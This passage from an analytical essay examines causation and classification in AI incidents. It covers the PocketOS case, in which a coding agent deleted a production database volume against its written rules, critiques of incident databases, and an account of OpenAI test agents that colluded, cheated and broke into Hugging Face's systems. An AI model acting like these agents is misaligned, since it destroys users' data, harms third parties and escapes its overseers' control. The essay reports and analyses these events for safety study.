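Some of the "if only" statements are also less certain than they sound. A token limited to staging could not have deleted production data. But Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably for the live service, and a token for the production environment might still have permitted the deletion. If so, choosing more carefully from Railway's list would not have prevented it, and Railway would have had to offer a different kind of token.

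The but-for test fails in the opposite way when two conditions would each have been enough to cause the harm. If PocketOS's backups had been inside the deleted volume and had also been corrupt for months, moving them elsewhere would have left Crane with corrupt files, and repairing them would not have stopped Railway from deleting them. Neither fault passes the test, so a strict investigator would report that neither caused the failure to restore the data.

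Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way round this in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They represent a situation as variables linked by equations, here:

no restoration = backups inside the volume OR backup files corrupt

An analyst testing whether one condition is a cause may set other variables to different values and ask whether the outcome depends on that condition. With the files set to "sound", restoration fails if the backups are inside the volume and succeeds if they are elsewhere, so the backups' location counts as a cause. With the backups set to "elsewhere", the same test makes the corruption a cause too. Halpern's 2015 revision lets analysts hold other variables only at their actual values. The two faults together are then the cause, and each is part of it. Under either version, the hospital's or the start-up's engineers would have two faults to repair.

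Halpern and Pearl restrict which changes count, because otherwise almost anything could become a cause. Suppose a second, equally powerful token had been in another file, and the agent would have used it if it had not found the first. Removing the first token would not have prevented the deletion, so that token fails the but-for test. On their account, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the agent never used the second token. The deletion then depends on the first token, which counts as a cause, while the second played no part and does not count. This matches common sense about what happened, although an engineer securing the system would want to remove both tokens.

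Their definition includes causes that the but-for test misses, but all five conditions of the real outage still qualify as causes, so it doesn't single out any one of them.

### What makes one cause stand out

Psychologists have found that people tend to select as the cause whatever departed from a norm. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in *Norm Theory* (1986) that an event brings to mind alternatives to it, and that people can more easily imagine a different outcome by changing something exceptional than by changing something routine. They described two drivers who had each been robbed by a hitchhiker, one who almost never gave lifts and one who often did. Most people expected the driver who rarely gave lifts to feel more regret, but they expected others to criticise the habitual one more. What counts as the exception therefore depends on the norm used, since the first driver had broken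 a personal habit but the second driver's habit was itself imprudent.

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe extended the idea to causes in *Cause and Norm* (2009). In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, but only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people mostly name the red wire as the cause, even though both were necessary. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what it would make sense to change.

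The people who explained the PocketOS deletion judged it by different norms. Crane expected an agent to obey its written rules and backups to survive a deletion, and by those norms Cursor and Railway had failed. Many programmers expect a company to protect its passwords and keep independent backups, so they saw the failure as Crane's. Railway users had discussed the risk to backups publicly months earlier. In the forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about accidentally wiping production data and losing the backups too, and another user suggested an offsite copy.

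Railway's norm for deletions seems to have changed within two weeks. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April deleted the wrong one, with the same command as in the PocketOS case. The post mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions through the dashboard. The endpoint had behaved as Railway intended, so the customer's mistake looked like the exception. After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab described the same behaviour as a departure from Railway's philosophy that customers should be able to undo every action.

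A cause also stands out when it is close in time to the harm. The agent sent the command nine seconds before the data was gone, while Crane had created the token earlier and Railway had designed the endpoint before that. The OECD's entry attributes the harm to the most recent of these causes, the agent's decision. But closeness is a poor guide to what to fix, since an earlier condition may be easier to change and may contribute to many more accidents.

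In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), R. G. Collingwood's idea of a cause centers on the condition a person can control. When a car skids on a corner and overturns, the driver identifies the cause as cornering too fast, the county surveyor as a bad road surface, and the manufacturer as a fault in the car's design. Railway could readily identify the missing delay before deletion as a cause because it had already built such a delay. An engineering article by Abdelwahab describes code that could delete a volume either immediately or later. Railway's customers could focus on their own backups. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one customer reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post.

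An interest in blame can also influence which cause people select. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), Mark Alicke told people about a driver who was speeding home and hit another car. They were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although the driving was the same. Hitchcock and Knobe doubt that blame explains the whole pattern, because people also single out the red wire, which nobody blames.

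Several of those explaining the deletion had something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers. Railway recommended its own tools for agents, and ServiceNow recommended its "AI Control Tower", which it sells to companies that use agents. These interests are a reason to check whether the recommended remedies work, but they don't prove the explanations false, and most of Crane's complaints about the endpoint turned out to be right. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported that "the integrated AI agent" had replaced a production database with an empty one while analysing a connection error. This is a single complaint without a published investigation, but it is enough to doubt that moving agents to a provider's own tools will solve the problem.

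Deciding whom to hold responsible is also different from finding causes. Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM, who argues that only humans can be accountable for what AI produces. Someone can accept that and still count the agent's command as a cause of the outage.

### Where the questions stop

An investigator who has selected one of these conditions still has to decide when to stop asking why. The agent could delete the volume because the token gave it full access. Crane had created such a token because Railway's process made the broadest kind the easiest to get. According to Abdelwahab, Railway had spent its first five years building for engineers, and many of its newer users had less experience and worked through agents. An investigator who stops at the token will advise customers to choose tokens more carefully. One who continues to Railway's process will recommend redesigning it, and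 one who continues to the change in users will recommend reviewing every command an agent might misuse.

Rasmussen, who created AcciMap, described three common stopping rules in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990). Analysts stop tracing causes when they run out of information, reach something abnormal but familiar, or find a cause they know how to cure.

All three reasons to stop looking for causes appear in the accounts of PocketOS. Information about the agent soon runs out, because its confession is weak evidence of why it sent the command, so most accounts say only that it "decided" to. Priebe finds a familiar abnormality in the token's excessive rights, which he calls a textbook violation of the rule that a user should have only the access a task requires. Railway stopped at the endpoint, for which it had a fix ready.

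Stopping there was reasonable for Railway, which needed to protect its customers within days. Later treating the endpoint as the origin of the accident would be misleading, though. Railway could add its delay without learning why the agent had treated deletion as a fix for mismatched credentials, but Cursor and Anthropic would need to know that to prevent the same behaviour on another company's servers.

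### Dekker's criticism and a reply

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to much "if only" reasoning. He argues that statements such as "they should have" or "they could have" describe a world that did not exist. An investigator is supposed to explain what people did, and a list of what they did not do doesn't explain it. Hindsight also makes such lists easy to write.

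Saying that Crane should have checked the token's rights doesn't explain why he saw no need to. He had created the token for a harmless purpose, and he says that Railway gave no warning of its wider powers. He had written explicit safety rules for the agent, was paying for what he considered the best model available, and had read Cursor's claims about guardrails against destructive commands. An investigator who takes these circumstances seriously will ask what Cursor and Railway had led him to expect, while one who stops at "should have checked" will probably recommend that founders be more careful.

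But investigators cannot do without counterfactuals. Saying that the missing delay contributed to the outage implies that a delay would have made a difference, and *Causation* (1973), by the philosopher David Lewis, builds a theory of causation on such statements. Remedies also depend on counterfactuals. Railway had reason to delay deletions only if it believed that a delay would reduce customers' data loss. Even advice to study people's circumstances assumes that doing so will reveal something investigators would otherwise have missed.

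Dekker's criticism is strongest against counterfactuals that replace an explanation of someone's conduct. It is much weaker against "with a 48-hour delay, Crane could have restored the volume", which makes no claim about what he ought to have known. Engineers can test this statement, unlike one about what Crane "should" have done, by deleting a volume of worthless data and trying to restore it. They could also run the same model a few hundred times in a copy of the staging system, varying its instructions, and count how often it deletes something.

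Testing a counterfactual about 24 April can only show what would have changed that accident. Several repairs would have prevented the outage or made it much shorter, so the accident alone is not enough to rank them. An organisation choosing between them needs to know how much harm each would prevent in future accidents.

### Ranking repairs by future harm

An analyst can calculate the expected harm that a repair would prevent. For each kind of future case, the analyst multiplies the number of cases by the hours of disruption in each and by the share of that disruption the repair would prevent, then adds up the results.

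The mix should include more than repeats of PocketOS. People and scripts also delete volumes by mistake. The customer did so on 13 April, and davidmreed, in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, lost one when an import went wrong in Terraform, a tool for managing servers automatically. Other losses happen inside a database while its volume stays in place. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted data from a production database, and the company responded by separating development databases from production ones (Fortune, 2025). Railway's delay does not cover such losses. When a customer asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the reply said the case differed from PocketOS because nobody had deleted the volume.

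Agents delete ordinary files too. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that one agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year of lecture notes.

All the numbers below are invented for illustration. The 100 cases represent one year's accidents at an imaginary group of companies.

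| Kind of case | Cases | Hours lost in each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a hosted volume | 15 | 30 | 450 |
| Person or script deletes a hosted volume | 25 | 30 | 750 |
| Agent deletes data inside a hosted database | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Person deletes data inside a hosted database | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Agent deletes ordinary files | 30 | 10 | 300 |

Suppose that training agents to ask first would prevent half the harm in every agent case. Narrower tokens would prevent 60% of the harm when an agent deletes a volume and 20% when a person or script does. A 48-hour delay would prevent 90% of the harm from deleted volumes, whoever deletes them. Separate backups with a rehearsed recovery procedure would prevent 70% of the harm to hosted data but none to ordinary files. The delay would therefore prevent 0.9 × (450 + 750) = 1,080 hours of harm.

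| Repair | Hours prevented, all 100 cases | Hours prevented, the 55 agent cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, rehearsed backups | 1,470 | 525 |
| 48-hour delay | 1,080 | 405 |
| Agents trained to ask first | 525 | 525 |
| Narrower tokens | 420 | 270 |

Each of the four measures might have prevented or shortened the PocketOS outage, but across all the cases the best prevents more than three times as much harm as the worst. Counting the work each measure requires can change the ranking. If the backups took 500 hours of work a year and the delay took 20, the delay would have a net saving of 1,060 hours, compared with 970 for the backups.

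Repairs also overlap. Once the delay is in place, only a tenth of the harm from deleted volumes remains, so narrower tokens would prevent 42 further hours instead of 420, assuming that the two repairs work independently. The lower figure is not a reason to ignore tokens, because the mix leaves out theft. Someone who steals a powerful token can copy private data, which a delay on deletion does not prevent.

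The choice of cases matters as much as the estimates. Across all 100 cases, the delay prevents about twice as much harm as training agents, but when only the agent cases are counted, training overtakes the delay and ties with backups. The PocketOS deletion appears on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, but the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April reported no AI involvement, so that loss falls outside the scope of an AI incident database. An analyst who ranked repairs from AI incidents alone would miss the people and scripts that the delay also protects, and would undervalue the delay even if every record were accurate.

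## The AI Incident Database and its rival classification schemes

An analyst who wants to rank fixes by the harm they would prevent has to know how often each kind of accident happens. For AI, analysts usually look for this in an incident database. The database's counts depend on which events people reported, how editors divided them into records, and how people or language models labeled those records.

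### From a news report to a record

A record in the AI Incident Database usually begins when someone reads a news article and submits it. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some use keyword alerts or translation software to find articles in other languages. An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. If it does, the editor adds it to the existing record of that event, or opens a new record if there isn't one. Labels for causes and types of harm are added later, if at all.

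The Tempe crash is Incident 4 in the AI Incident Database. The record has a one-sentence description and 25 news reports, 22 of them from 2018, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. A Quartz report published the day after the crash wrongly places Elaine Herzberg at a crosswalk. Six headlines mention what the operator was watching on her phone, and two name Uber's software as the cause. Anyone who classifies the crash from these articles can find support for either explanation.

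### What counts as one incident

Some events are hard to fit into a record. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, discuss a scandal in the Netherlands in which officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. A discriminatory algorithm was partly to blame. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. An editor could open one record for the whole scandal or one for every family, and the choice would greatly change the total number of records.

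Repetition causes a similar problem, because a translation system with a gender bias can make the same mistake for many people. The editors group such cases as "variants" of the first one if they share its causes, its harms and the AI system involved. In other cases it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed. For example, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The database includes this as a harm to society, but Paeth and colleagues consider such incidents perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare with others.

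They also think that some facts will always be missing. A company may not have kept the logs, or customers may have changed the system in ways its developer never saw, so even a law requiring reports would leave gaps. Often nobody can determine whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

A count of incidents in the database gives every record the same weight. *A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes* is a single record, so it adds as much to the count as the one crash in Tempe.

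*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives totals of 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD, the monitor automatically retrieves news events with AI-related tags from a service called Event Registry, and a language model uses a summary of each event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software groups articles within a moving window of four days, so a report on a lawsuit months after an accident can produce a second record of the same accident. The monitor also picks up stories that describe a general pattern rather than a particular event.

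Duplicates can exaggerate a trend. For the same paper, researchers searched the monitor for U.S. cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Duplicates do not explain the whole difference between the two databases, though. *Whose Risks Count?* screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged those that described the same incident. The monitor still contributed 6,129 incidents, more than twice as many as the AI Incident Database and a third collection combined, so it evidently finds many events that volunteers miss.

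Records can also combine events that an investigator would want to separate. The OECD's *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) covers several crashes under one heading. Its machine-written explanation states that the federal investigation "confirms the AI system's involvement in these harms". An agency normally opens an investigation to find out what happened, so opening one does not confirm that the AI system was involved.

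### The classification schemes

The AI Incident Database has hosted several taxonomies from early on. McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that people can reasonably classify the same incident differently. The first taxonomy came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, whose staff and students applied it to every incident then in the database.

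The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes this first version. It has fields for the severity of the harm, the level of intent and the system's autonomy, among others. Its field for causes covers only those "within AI system" and has three main options:

- "specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers or operators really wanted;
- "robustness" means that it operated unsafely because of its surroundings or the inputs it received;
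- "assurance" means that nobody could adequately monitor or control it.

CSET's second version focuses on harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. People usually cannot observe intangible harm directly.

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is a taxonomy of technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, the annotator marks each label "known" if it almost certainly applies, or "potential" if it probably does. The annotator also attaches the passage from the news report that supports the label, and can add an explanation. A "known" failure therefore means that the annotator is nearly certain of it, often without a technical investigation to rely on.

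Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied two more taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether an AI or a human was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The researchers built both to organise published descriptions of AI risks, and the taxonomies were applied to events only later.

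### The labels on the Tempe crash

The page for the Tempe crash displays labels from MIT's taxonomies and from CSET's second version. A language model assigned the MIT labels.

| Field | Label | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | Uber | Uber should make the changes |
| MIT: main cause | AI | The software caused the death |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Nobody meant to cause harm |
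| MIT: timing | Post-deployment | A product already in use failed |
| MIT: subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | The car needed better software |
| CSET: "special interest" intangible harm | No | The case did not involve matters such as discrimination |

MIT's label puts the crash under AI, whereas the NTSB's probable cause would put it under human error. Both fields allow only one main cause, so a count based on either leaves out the other causes.

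MIT's own definitions make the label debatable. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* taxonomy defines the field as the entity "presented as the main cause of the risk", and gives choosing poor training data as an example of a human cause. By that standard, the Uber engineers' decisions about emergency braking also look like a human cause. The words "presented as" made sense for sorting published descriptions of risks, but when the source is a set of news reports, they make the label depend partly on which articles the classifier reads.

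The label for timing is harder to defend. MIT's researchers counted a product as deployed when end users, not just developers, were using it. Uber's car was a test vehicle with a company operator at the wheel and no customers. It was arguably deployed in the ordinary sense, since it was on a public road, but not by MIT's definition. The mistake matters because all six of the NTSB's recommendations concerned how companies test automated cars and how authorities oversee them. A regulator writing rules for testing who searched the database for accidents before deployment would miss this one.

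Other subdomains would also fit. "Overreliance and unsafe use" describes an operator who trusted the car too much, and "governance failure" describes Arizona's light oversight. Those labels would point towards monitoring operators or regulating tests. The first version of CSET's scheme allowed several causes at once. In the AI Incident Database, annotators who applied it to an earlier case, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, chose both "specification" and "assurance". That record gives readers reason to ask about both the software's design and who was supervising it.

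### How categories change the counts

The database's page on the MIT taxonomies gives totals for 988 incidents. The most common problem depends on whether one counts by subdomain or by domain.

| Categories | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | Lack of capability or robustness (253) | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (193) |
| 7 domains | Malicious actors and misuse (283) | AI system safety, failures and limitations (261) |

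Each incident has the same labels in both rows. The domain for malicious actors adds 84 cases of disinformation and surveillance, and 6 of cyberattacks and weapons, to the 193 cases of fraud. Lack of capability gains only 8 cases from the other subdomains in its domain. A government that can fund only one programme might choose better testing based on the first row, but better policing based on the second.

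Merging categories can also make companies look better at disclosing AI risks. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, and counts an incident as missed if the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. One group of incidents covered disinformation, damage to public information and the concentration of power. When risks were sorted into 24 types, companies missed 98% of these incidents. The figure fell to 58% with seven broader domains, and to 33% when any mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure. In the seven-domain version, a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate also counts as a warning about damage to public information. The researchers chose the 24 types because they were the coarsest set that kept such risks separate, which seems right.

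GMF's confidence labels have a similar effect. Among "known" technical failures, distributional bias ranks fourth, with 39 incidents. Generalisation failure, in which a system does badly in conditions unlike those it learned from, ranks first, with 68. If an analyst adds the "potential" labels, distributional bias gains 25 incidents and moves up to second. Leaving out the uncertain labels therefore favours failures that journalists can see from outside, such as a car hitting something. Establishing a bias in the data usually requires access to the system.

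Large "unknown" categories leave even more room for interpretation. In CSET's first version, annotators recorded that harm had occurred in 41 of 100 incidents and had been narrowly avoided in 15, and they could not tell in the other 44. An analyst who drops the unclear cases will report that 73% of incidents caused harm. The true figure could be anywhere from 41% to 85%, depending on how many of the unclear cases caused harm.

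Some categories describe the visible failure without identifying its cause. "Lack of capability or robustness" means that a system failed to perform reliably, which was already clear from the car hitting someone. It is the most common of the 24 subdomains and covers about a quarter of the 988 incidents. The label includes both Tesla's vehicle failures and poorly performing robots in its factory, as *Whose Risks Count?* points out, so an engineer could not use it to choose a repair.

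Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy of methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF includes transformers, but the goals it records most often are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24). In MIT's newer classification of the database, the most common purpose is making deepfake videos. Adding categories to keep up makes new totals harder to compare with old ones.

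The labels for intent show how difficult such comparisons are. CSET's annotators classed 4 of 100 early incidents as deliberate or expected. The database's MIT page lists 416 of 988, or 42%, as intentional, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* puts the share at 51%. Part of the rise is probably real, because cheap deepfake tools have made fraud easier. But CSET also put 24 incidents in an "unclear" category, and defined intent by whether the system behaved as the people responsible for it expected. The two MIT figures use the same taxonomy on the same database and still differ by nine points. They may cover different periods, and without matching dates nobody can say how much of that gap reflects a change in the world.

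### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure behind the HFACS scores, has this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label the main cause of the same 100 incidents. Each chooses "AI" for 70 and "human" for 30, roughly the proportions in MIT's labels. They both choose "AI" for 60 incidents and both choose "human" for 20, so they agree on 80%. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "AI" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on "human" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), or 58% in all. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which means the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

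Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every case falls into one category. In MIT's field for timing, 958 of the 988 incidents are labeled "post-deployment". If two annotators each chose that label for 97 of 100 incidents and agreed on 96, kappa would be only 0.31, because chance alone would give them about 94% agreement. They would have agreed on just one of the five incidents that either of them placed before deployment, which are the incidents a researcher studying testing needs.

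Merging categories can raise raw agreement without improving kappa. In one check for *Whose Risks Count?*, two language models judged whether a company's warnings described the harm in an incident specifically, generally or not at all. They agreed on 88% of cases. Combining the first two answers raised agreement to 98% but left kappa at 0.79.

Published figures for agreement between human annotators of the AI Incident Database are hard to find. Two CSET annotators independently classify each incident under the second version of CSET's taxonomy. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. They do not give a kappa, but the database treats each annotator's answers as a separate taxonomy, so it should be possible to calculate one.

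Some differences may come from the form. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* has a question about whether an incident was a developer's test "in operational conditions", which is what happened in Tempe. The definition underneath gives both "yes" and "no" as the answer for a test in controlled conditions, which looks like a copying error from the previous question. An annotator who relied on the question would answer "yes" for Tempe, while one who followed the definition could reasonably answer "maybe".

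### Classification by language models

Human annotators have not kept up with the database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, it held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from the second version of CSET's taxonomy and 188 had them from GMF's. Simon Mylius therefore built a tool that uses a language model to classify all the reports. The AI Incident Database describes the tool as a proof of concept. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents the results for 1,600 incidents, using MIT's categories and a severity scale based on CSET's work.

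MIT states that the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the experts agree. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test on 10 incidents, with at least one from each of the seven domains. Ten incidents are enough to show which fields cause problems but far too few to establish an error rate. If a model matched the experts on 8 of 10 incidents, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

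*Whose Risks Count?* reports more extensive figures. Claude Opus 5.5 coded all 9,001 incidents, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of them. The table gives the range of kappa over three runs.

| What the models had to identify | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Whether the harm arose in the system, its use or its effects on society | 0.73–0.80 |
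| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who deployed it | 0.66–0.84 |

On a sample of 100 incidents, the larger model also reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder. These are good results, better than many for accident investigators using HFACS. But the two models come from the same company and may share biases in how they classify incidents, and the human comparison used only one coder.

Agreement was weakest on deployers, a term that people already use in different ways. When hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. The researchers instead used the definitions in European law to decide who had provided or deployed each system. Counts of incidents by deployer will therefore differ between the two sources even if nobody makes a mistake.

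A language model is also more likely than a group of students to repeat the same error across many records. If one student takes "post-deployment" to mean "on a public road", a few records will be wrong, but a model that makes the same mistake may mislabel nearly every test car in the database, and a second run will probably produce the same labels.

Models have one large advantage over people in classifying incidents. Because the database keeps the original reports, a model can reclassify every old record whenever someone changes a category or corrects a definition. This removes much of the difficulty that Sidhu and colleagues see in revising taxonomies, but reclassification cannot supply facts that the reporters never had.

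### Events that never reach the database

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six stages between a harm and a public record. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. A fatal crash involving an automated car passes all six stages easily, but a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may fail at any of them.

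Small differences at each stage compound. Suppose that 80% of car crashes pass each of the six stages, but only 50% of unfair credit decisions do. About 26% of the crashes would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the credit decisions. Even if the two were equally common, the database would contain about 17 crashes for every unfair credit decision.

McGregor acknowledged such biases when the first taxonomy appeared. Most people who submitted incidents lived in English-speaking countries, and the database was only in English. Many early reports came from people at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, the industry and civil society group that then hosted the database. McGregor considered this a major reason Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the companies with the most incidents. Even so, more than half the incidents involved systems from much smaller organisations.

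Researchers can lose further incidents when they match the database to other sources. Misuse by malicious actors made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could compare with company filings. Many deepfake scams and similar cases could not be compared because nobody had named the company whose system the criminals used. System failures look far more important in the smaller set partly because a failed product usually has a known maker.

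News-based records also lack a denominator, the number of times people used a system without harm. A rising count may mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tried to separate these explanations for American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In the table, "harmful" means the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

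| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The records increased sixfold, and the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but the risk in any one conversation fell by almost half. The estimates suggest that the companies' safeguards improved while use grew faster. Someone who looked only at the records might conclude that the safeguards were getting worse, which would call for a different response.

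The estimates are rough because they extend figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion services popular with teenagers, which may behave quite differently. The researchers' model gave a 59% probability that use had grown but the risk per conversation had not, and a 32% probability that the data supported no classification.

In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. They accept that news coverage is poor evidence of why systems failed, but consider it much better evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers reacted afterwards. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the system, who had been harmed and how badly.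 News bias matters less for this purpose because publicity is part of what they were studying, but their findings still describe only incidents that received publicity.

### The case for categories

Categories lose information, but a database without them would be little more than an archive of articles. Nobody planning rules for chatbots can read every report on 1,460 incidents, and a search for particular words will miss events that journalists described differently. Even a poor label can help a reader find the relevant records. Readers can also see many of the distortions above only because the database publishes its categories, definitions and totals. An analyst who formed an impression from a few hundred articles would have similar biases, and nobody could check them.

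Keeping several taxonomies side by side helps too. MIT labels AI as the main cause of the Tempe crash, but CSET's second version has a category for systems that a human can observe and override, which would fit the same car. A reader who saw both would have a reason to ask about the operator. GMF also keeps the supporting text and the annotator's reasons, so a later reader can disagree with one judgement without starting again.

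This works only where the taxonomies overlap, and the human labels cover a small part of the database. Adding more taxonomies will not help with anything they all leave out. CSET's first version records causes within the AI system, and GMF records technical failures. MIT has a subdomain for weak regulation, but a record labeled "lack of capability or robustness" cannot also be given that one. None of the four taxonomies has a field for how a company staffed, trained or supervised the people who worked with its system. Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two would be missing from a count based on any one of them or on all four combined.

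## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in the accounts of different investigators

The AI Incident Database's counts leave out a company's own decisions partly because the database's editors rarely have more than news reports to work from. In the summer of 2026, several groups wrote much longer accounts of a single incident at OpenAI, and some of the groups had the logs of the AI agents involved.

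In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a task from a test called ExploitGym, breaking into a program through one specific weakness and retrieving a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Many agents got stuck. They began leaving messages for each other in shared internal software and pooled their attempts to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, with no human directing them, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got past both companies' safeguards by combining previously unknown software flaws with credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

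### The accounts and what they covered

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) published a notice identifying the agents as its own. Hugging Face followed on 27 July with a timeline accurate to the minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reports that the timeline ran to 23 pages and that OpenAI contributed to it. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, an online summary, quotes Hugging Face as saying it had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

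Two more accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had spent six days working at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

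| | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 and 27 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What happened, and what can models now do? | How did the intruder get in, and what did it reach? | What happened, why did safeguards fail, and how can OpenAI prevent a repeat? | What did the agents do, why, and how did they work together? |
| Period | The test and the break-in, without dates | 9–13 July | 20 April to late July | Mainly 7–13 July |
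| Evidence | Preliminary internal findings | About 17,600 recovered actions | Internal logs and records of training and test runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Unit of analysis | An intrusion by models | An intrusion | An organisation's systems and the models it trained | A group of agents |
| Causes named | Fixation on the test; unknown software flaws | Flaws in Hugging Face's own software | Cheating, persistence, messages between agents, weak containment | Unsolvable tasks, a false belief about the scoring, a shared message board, long running times |
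| Changes proposed | Tighter infrastructure, patches, better protection of tests | Close the flaws, rebuild machines, replace credentials, alert staff faster | Changes to security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response | None, because remedies were out of scope |

The unit of analysis affects what a reader thinks to ask. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI counted two models, an internal research model that did most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for heads of corporate security, and in presenting it describes "an OpenAI model" that broke out of its test environment. That is a fair short description, but someone who read only that would have no reason to ask how hundreds of separate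 agents came to cooperate.

### From a security incident to a failure of alignment

Hugging Face responded as companies usually do to an intrusion. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its most unusual advice was to keep a capable AI model ready on one's own machines. During the investigation, commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face did not discuss why the agents had attacked, which it had no way of knowing on 16 July.

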